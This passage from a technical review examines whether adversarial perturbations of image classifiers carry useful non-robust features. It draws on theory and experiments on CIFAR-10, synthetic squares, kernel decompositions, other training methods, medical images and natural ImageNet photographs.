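If the second network trains on perturbed images instead, its weights change in directions that matter for clean images, but those changes come from the original images paired with their new labels. The changes mostly cancel out when the targets are random, and the network learns the wrong rule when the targets are shifted. Both outcomes match the experiments with the combined loss.

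The same formula may explain why the combined loss works. With two classes and the simplest loss, the true class is −t whenever the target is wrong, and each attack step moves in the direction

t · (∇f(x) − average of ∇f_i(x)).

Wide networks trained on the same data for the same time have nearly the same weighted sum of training inputs in their gradients, so subtracting the average gradient of ten other networks from that of the attacked network f removes this sum. This leaves f's own remainder, plus the averaged remainders of the ten others, which have about a third of its length. Moving an input in this direction raises f's score because f's gradient contains that remainder. It barely affects a newly trained network, whose remainder is nearly perpendicular to f's. Nakkiran observed this, and it fits BenShmuel's finding that adversarial directions are almost perpendicular before training.

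Deep networks trained on CIFAR-10 are not lazy, and their images only approximately occupy a subspace. Separate training runs also differ in the order of the data, so starting weights may explain only part of a network's peculiarities. Still, there is some evidence from networks with more than two layers. Melamed and colleagues trained three-layer networks on MNIST digits reduced to 32 dimensions and found that smaller starting weights in the first layer made the networks harder to fool with perturbations outside the data's subspace, but made almost no difference for perturbations inside it. If the inference is right, weak perturbations from such networks should also be easier for a second network to learn from.

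### Black and white squares

A network can also become vulnerable to adversarial perturbations by memorizing wrong labels. Nakkiran demonstrates this with CIFAR-10-sized images that are all black or all white. Black pixels are −1 and white pixels are +1, each with random noise of up to 0.1, and 10% of the labels are wrong. The data has no predictive direction that a small perturbation could reverse. A linear classifier that averages the pixels can tell black from white even if an attacker changes every pixel by up to 0.9.

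Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these images until it fit 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. Changing each pixel by 0.01 then flipped the network's answer on almost every test image. This fragility appeared only when both kinds of noise were present. A network trained for only one pass through the data was still robust, so the fragility came from fitting the wrong labels later in training.

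Part of this follows from the geometry. Any two white images differ by at most 0.2 in each pixel, so if a network has memorized even one white training image as "black", an attacker can turn any white test image into that one by changing each pixel by at most 0.2. Changes one-twentieth that size were enough to fool the network in the experiment.

Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, prove a general version. Suppose N balls of radius r/2 cover all possible inputs, and a random fraction η of the training labels is wrong. If there are at least (8N/η) · ln(2N/δ) training examples, then with probability 1 − δ, any classifier that fits every label can be fooled on at least a quarter of inputs by perturbations of size r. For the squares, two balls are enough when r = 0.2, so about 1,000 examples satisfy the condition at 99% confidence. At r =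 0.01, the number of balls is about 20 to the power of 3,072, so no training set of realistic size satisfies it.

No general theorem could close that gap without further assumptions, since Paleka and Sanyal give an example in which a classifier fits exponentially many noisy labels and remains robust almost everywhere. The extra fragility of real networks must therefore come from the kind of solution training finds or from special properties of the data.

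*How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020) shows that real image sets such as CIFAR-10 and MNIST also contain wrong labels, and identifies memorized label noise as a source of vulnerability even in networks with high test accuracy. In Paleka and Sanyal's experiments, however, human labelers' mistakes harmed robustness less than random errors at the same rate, so the squares probably overstate the effect for ordinary photographs. The squares example shows that a network can be fragile even when its data have no fragile features. But Nakkiran did not train a second network on perturbed squares, and only the combined-loss experiments test what a second network learns from such weaknesses.

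## Are the directions in the perturbations non-robust features of the data?

According to the non-robust-feature hypothesis, the patterns in a perturbation help predict the class of clean images, and a small perturbation can reverse these patterns. The proofs by Kumano and colleagues address only the first claim. In their theorems, the class information lies along a weighted sum of training inputs, and this direction is often a robust feature under the formal definition.

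### When is a sum of training images robust?

Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, writes the earlier formula for a linear feature under attack in terms of a direction a. If the data have mean zero and ⟨a, x⟩ has a standard deviation of s(a), the robust usefulness of f(x) = ⟨a, x⟩/s(a), meaning its correlation with the label under attack, is

E[y · f(x)] − ε · |a|/s(a).

The ratio |a|/s(a) measures the feature's sensitivity.

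If a has length 1, the formula simplifies to (m − ε)/s(a), where m is the average of y⟨a, x⟩. Geometrically, m is the average distance from an input to the feature's decision boundary, with the distance counted as negative when the input is on the wrong side. A linear feature is therefore robust exactly when the allowed perturbations are shorter than m. The table applies the formula to examples from earlier sections.

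| Setting | Average distance m | Perturbation length ε | Usefulness | Robust usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear example, 1,000 training inputs | 2.06 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| Shifted clouds in 100 dimensions | 3 | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Exactly orthogonal training inputs of length R | R/√N | below 0.155 · R/√N | 1 | above 0.84 |
| One visible and one faint coordinate | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.91 | −0.91 |

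In the first three settings, a second classifier can learn from random targets even though the direction is robust. For orthogonal data, the proof's limit on ε guarantees that the direction is robust, because perturbations within that limit cannot push any training input across the boundary. That row covers only the training inputs, but the new inputs that the proof treats as typical lie much farther from the boundary. The direction is non-robust in the last row, which is the example where a maximum-likelihood classifier succeeded with flipped labels.

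The choice of labels explains this difference. As shown earlier, an averaging classifier can learn from flipped labels only if ε exceeds the training inputs' average distance to the first boundary. With plenty of data, that distance is m, so the classifier can learn from flipped labels only when the direction is non-robust. The random-target theorems don't require this condition.

A larger budget can also turn a robust direction into a non-robust one, and the wide-network theorem allows any budget ε. In the earlier example of two CIFAR-10 classes with slightly different average pictures, m is about 0.54, so the direction between the averages would be only just robust at the original budget of 0.5.

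### Features that are fragile for the wrong reason

Goh also looked for useful, non-robust features in real data, using the images of trucks and frogs in CIFAR-10. Goh tested the singular vectors of the data, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the images vary along them. High-frequency directions, which describe fine detail, were less useful and less robust, and no single direction was clearly both useful and non-robust. Goh then constructed useful, non-robust features in two ways.

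One construction adds up many weak, fragile directions. For example, if the class means are ±0.0025 along each of 1,000 independent directions, with a standard deviation of 0.05, each direction predicts the label with only 52% accuracy, but their sum reaches 94%. The average distance to the sum's decision boundary is just 0.08, so a perturbation of length 0.5 easily reverses the prediction. Goh considers this construction closest to what Ilyas and colleagues had in mind.

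The other construction mixes a useful, robust feature with a fragile one unrelated to the label. One coordinate equals 5y, and another is random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation, adding the results and rescaling gives a feature with a usefulness of 0.71 that predicts the label with 84% accuracy. At ε = 0.5, its robust usefulness is about −35, so the definition counts it as useful and non-robust. But the noise coordinate, which causes nearly all of the feature's fragility, contributes none of its usefulness.

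The original researchers reply that their experiment rules this case out, and for the shifted-target set this is convincing. With flipped labels, an attack on the mixed feature moves the noise coordinate by almost 0.5 and the useful one by only 0.001. The useful coordinate still indicates the original class, so a second classifier that relies on it learns the wrong rule. A classifier that relies on the noise coordinate can only guess on clean inputs. Neither outcome could explain 43.7% accuracy with ten classes.

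Results with random targets are less decisive, because the perturbations slightly change the useful coordinate, and a classifier with enough data could learn from even this small leakage. Goh considers it an open problem to find a concise definition that separates the two constructions.

Nakkiran objects more broadly that every distribution has non-robust features under this definition. Every robust feature even has a non-robust counterpart with the same values on all the data. For example, suppose all the data lie in a subspace, and let v be a unit vector perpendicular to it. Adding c⟨v, x⟩ to a robust feature f doesn't change its values on the data, because ⟨v, x⟩ is always zero there, but it makes the feature more sensitive to perturbations along v. If f has a usefulness of 0.9 and the perturbation budget is 0.5, any c above 1.8 makes the new feature's robust usefulness negative.

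After training, a two-layer network can keep its starting weights in directions where the data have no component. Under the definition, that network's score would count as a useful, non-robust feature, even though a perturbation along those directions contains no class information.

The definition could be restricted to features that a certain kind of network learns from the data. The features would then depend partly on the network, which weakens the claim that they belong to the data. Nakkiran wanted a definition based only on the geometry of the data but knew of no satisfactory one.

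### What the Gaussian model proves

Ilyas and colleagues prove three theorems about the Gaussian model introduced earlier, in which a maximum-likelihood classifier learns the class mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ.

Theorem 1 measures how much an adversary can raise the loss, which in this model is the negative log-likelihood of an input under its own class. The adversary pays a penalty for longer perturbations, and a constant C sets its size. Up to a constant factor, the increase in loss is

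tr[(I + (CΣ − I)⁻¹)²] − d,

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. For a fixed total variance, the increase is smallest when the data vary equally in every direction. With C = 4 and two coordinates that each have variance 1, for example, it is 1.6. If the variances are 1.7 and 0.3, it is 35.4, almost all of it from the second coordinate.

The formula does not contain μ, so a direction with little variance is fragile in this sense whether or not the classes differ along it. The adversary's best perturbation, (CΣ − I)⁻¹(x − yμ), exaggerates the input's random deviation from its own class mean rather than aiming at the other class. That deviation is independent of the label, so a second classifier trained on these perturbations alone would learn nothing about the classes, and the theorem therefore does not describe perturbation learning.

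Theorem 2 covers robust training, in a slightly simplified version of the problem and for small enough ε. The classifier still learns the true mean, but it replaces Σ with

½Σ + (1/λ)I + √(Σ/λ + ¼Σ²),

where 1/λ tends to grow with the perturbation budget. In the example with a visible and a faint coordinate, the ordinary classifier gives them weights of 0.2 and 20. With 1/λ = 0.1, robust training leaves the visible weight almost unchanged and reduces the faint one to about 1.5. The average distance to the boundary rises from 0.25 to 0.87, so at ε = 0.5 the classifier's direction is now robust.

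Theorem 3 states that, for the least favorable class means, the robust classifier's gradient aligns better with the line between the classes than the standard classifier's does. In the same example, the cosine similarity between the gradient and that line rises from 0.05 to 0.17.

None of the three theorems covers training a second classifier on relabeled perturbations, but Theorem 2 helps interpret the work of Kumano and colleagues. As 1/λ grows, the learned covariance approaches a multiple of the identity matrix, and the classifier's direction approaches μ. The average of the training inputs, each multiplied by its label, also approaches μ as the number of samples grows. In the Gaussian model, the direction in the perturbation theorems is therefore close to the one strong robust training would learn, rather than the one ordinary maximum-likelihood training learns.

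### Perturbations from a robust network

The theorems may therefore fit the control experiment of Ilyas and colleagues, in which an adversarially trained first network produced the relabeled sets, better than they fit the main experiment. The second networks trained on those sets beat chance when the targets were random but mostly learned the wrong rule when the targets were shifted, as averaging classifiers do when the perturbations are short.

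The paper's appendix also shows that, for sets built with the robust network, accuracy on clean test images fell during training. The second networks probably picked up some class information early and lost it as they learned the visible but wrong associations or memorized individual labels. The reported accuracies come from the end of training, so they may understate how much information these perturbations contain.

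The second networks probably learned so little from these perturbations because, by Goh's formula, features with low sensitivity hardly change under a perturbation of length 0.5, so the visible content of the images remains the stronger signal. Only the first network differed between the two experiments, so the difference in results is good evidence that ordinary perturbations lie along much more fragile directions than those of a robust network.

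### Separating features with a kernel

A more direct approach is to split a trained network into individual features and test each one. *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?* (Tsilivis and Kempe, 2022) does this for infinitely wide networks trained with squared loss. For such networks, the average prediction after training depends only on the training labels Y and the neural tangent kernel Θ.

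Let λ_i and v_i be the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of the matrix of kernel values between training inputs, X. The prediction at x is a sum of features

f_i(x) = (1/λ_i) · Θ(x, X)ᵀ v_i v_iᵀ Y.

Tsilivis and Kempe measured each feature's usefulness by its accuracy as a classifier on held-out images, rather than its correlation with the label. They measured robustness by the accuracy that remained after attacking the feature with a single gradient step. They used all ten MNIST digits and two CIFAR-10 classes, cars and airplanes, with several fully connected and convolutional kernels.

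Features with the largest eigenvalues tended to be robust. For one CIFAR-10 image, the top five looked similar across seven kernels, and two of them seemed to capture the dominant color and horizontal edges. Many others among the first 100 features were accurate on clean images but failed under attack, and these looked like noise. This is probably the clearest demonstration that a model trained on photographs contains separate robust and non-robust features. The attack was a single gradient step, which is weak, so some features that withstood it might fail against a stronger one.

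Tsilivis and Kempe built kernel classifiers from only the robust features, but these classifiers could not reach good accuracy without losing robustness.

The decomposition also shows which features the wide-network theorem emphasizes. After training for time t with squared loss, feature i has a weight of 1 − exp(−λ_i t), so features with large eigenvalues are learned first and the others eventually catch up. With the simplest loss, −y · f(x), the network's learned score is proportional to Σ λ_i f_i(x), so a feature whose eigenvalue is 100 times smaller has 100 times less weight, however long training lasts. The theorem's sum of training inputs should therefore favor robust features, and a proof for shifted targets would probably need a loss that lets the fragile ones catch up.

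Tsilivis and Kempe did not train a second network on their features. But their kernel-based perturbations eventually reduced the accuracy of wide two-layer networks to 0%, so the kernel's fragile features are relevant to real networks, at least in the lazy regime.

### Do the features help other kinds of training?

A pattern might help a network predict labels without being useful for anything else. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* tests this with four ways of training a network:

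- supervised learning, which predicts labels
- contrastive learning, which matches altered copies of the same image
- masked image modeling, which fills in hidden patches
- diffusion, which removes added noise

The last three do not use labels. After training, a linear classifier on the network's internal features measures how well those features separate the classes.

The study uses the kind of dataset mentioned earlier, not the random-target or shifted-target sets. Each image is altered to have a similar effect on a trained network's last hidden layer to that of another image, and it receives that other image's label. An adversarially trained network produces the robust set, and an ordinary one produces the non-robust set. In the original experiment on CIFAR-10, networks reached 85.4% accuracy on clean images after training on the robust set and 87.7% after training on the non-robust set,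 so the two kinds of feature seemed about equally useful.

The table gives results for Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. Each figure is the accuracy from training on the altered images divided by the accuracy from training on natural images with the same method.

| Training method | Robust set | Non-robust set |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 0.880 | 0.645 |
| Diffusion | 0.861 | 0.141 |
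| Contrastive | 0.775 | 0.074 |

On CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio among the four methods was 0.791 for the robust set and 0.307 for the non-robust set. The paper concludes that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one kind of training rather than real features.

The comparison somewhat favors the robust features, because the procedure could change images in the robust set without limit but those in the non-robust set by at most 0.5. A method that reconstructs images or matches copies of them gains little from learning such a faint pattern, even if the pattern predicts the class well. Under the original definition, a pattern that correlates with the label is useful whether or not other training methods detect it.

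Some training methods without labels can learn from faint patterns, however. When a contrastively trained network produced the non-robust set from images, contrastive learning reached 41.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while supervised learning reached only 22.2%. The reverse case is closer than the ratios suggest. The paper reports a ratio of 0.433 for features from a supervised network. Multiplied by the contrastive network's 78.5% accuracy on natural images, this would give about 34% accuracy, still well above chance.

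The same study gives reason to doubt that robust features are always robust. It trained ordinary networks on a robust version of CIFAR-10 and tested them with AutoAttack, which is stronger than PGD alone. In one version of the experiment, supervised accuracy was about 12% under changes of up to 4/255 per pixel. Adding random crops and flips during training raised accuracy under attack from 8.2% to 19.5% at a perturbation length of 0.5. A feature that a robust network uses safely can therefore become fragile when another network learns it. These results make it harder to treat robustness as a property of the data alone, which was also part of Nakkiran's objection.

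### Medical images

The relabeling result also extends to medical images. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, repeated the random-target experiment on five medical tasks, including tissue slides, chest X-rays and ultrasound. They attacked only images that the first network classified correctly, changed each pixel by at most 4/255, and trained a second network of the same type.

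All five second networks performed well above chance. On tissue slides, the second network's balanced accuracy (which gives every class equal weight) was 59.2%, compared with 11% for guessing and 88.6% for ordinary training. On X-rays for pneumonia, it was 81.6%, compared with 50% for guessing and 83.7% for an adversarially trained network.

Mouton and colleagues conclude that the second networks must have relied on non-robust features alone. Choosing targets at random does not establish this, because the attack can also leak robust features into the images. The description of the experiment does not make clear whether a target could equal the true class. If it could not, every label in the two-class pneumonia task was flipped, which would make the 81.6% much stronger evidence.

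Tests on images corrupted by blur, noise or altered contrast give some further support. The second networks' accuracy fell to slightly above chance on most tasks, as expected if they relied on fragile patterns. Ordinary networks also lost much of their accuracy, while adversarially trained ones usually did better. On corrupted tissue slides, the adversarially trained network scored 45.8% and the ordinary one 24.9%. A shifted-target version of the experiment would separate leakage from non-robust features more clearly.

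### When fragile features mislead

A feature can be useful on average and still point to the wrong class in some images. In *Natural Jammers*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases among 50,000 unaltered ImageNet photographs by comparing ordinary networks with adversarially trained ones.

An adversarially trained ResNet-50 correctly classified 2,140 images (4.3%) that an ordinary ResNet-50 got wrong, and the reverse was true for 5,002 images (10.0%). If these disagreements come from fragile features, the features help more than twice as often as they hurt. Across 17 adversarially trained networks, each paired with an ordinary one of the same architecture, the share of images that only the adversarially trained network classified correctly ranged from 3.1% to 5.3%.

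Removing fine detail from the 2,140 images let the ordinary network classify 31.8% of them correctly. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that high-frequency patterns had caused its errors. But they chose these images because the network had gotten them wrong, so its accuracy could only rise, and almost any small change would probably correct some borderline cases. A useful control would be to remove fine detail from images on which two ordinary networks disagree.

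Borderline cases could also explain what happened when Zhang and colleagues cropped 2% from the edges. In a rerun that tracked individual images, 738 of the 2,140 left the group and 873 others joined it. The affected images also depended heavily on the network, and the groups for two different architectures typically overlapped by less than 15% of their combined size. This suggests that many of these errors come from quirks of individual networks rather than from misleading patterns in the data that any network would learn.

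The researchers also transplanted the fine detail of misclassified images into images that both networks classified correctly. The ordinary network gave the new image the same wrong label in only 0.17% of cases. Unlike perturbations of a linear boundary, these patterns seem to depend on the picture around them. A weighted sum of raw training images cannot represent that dependence.
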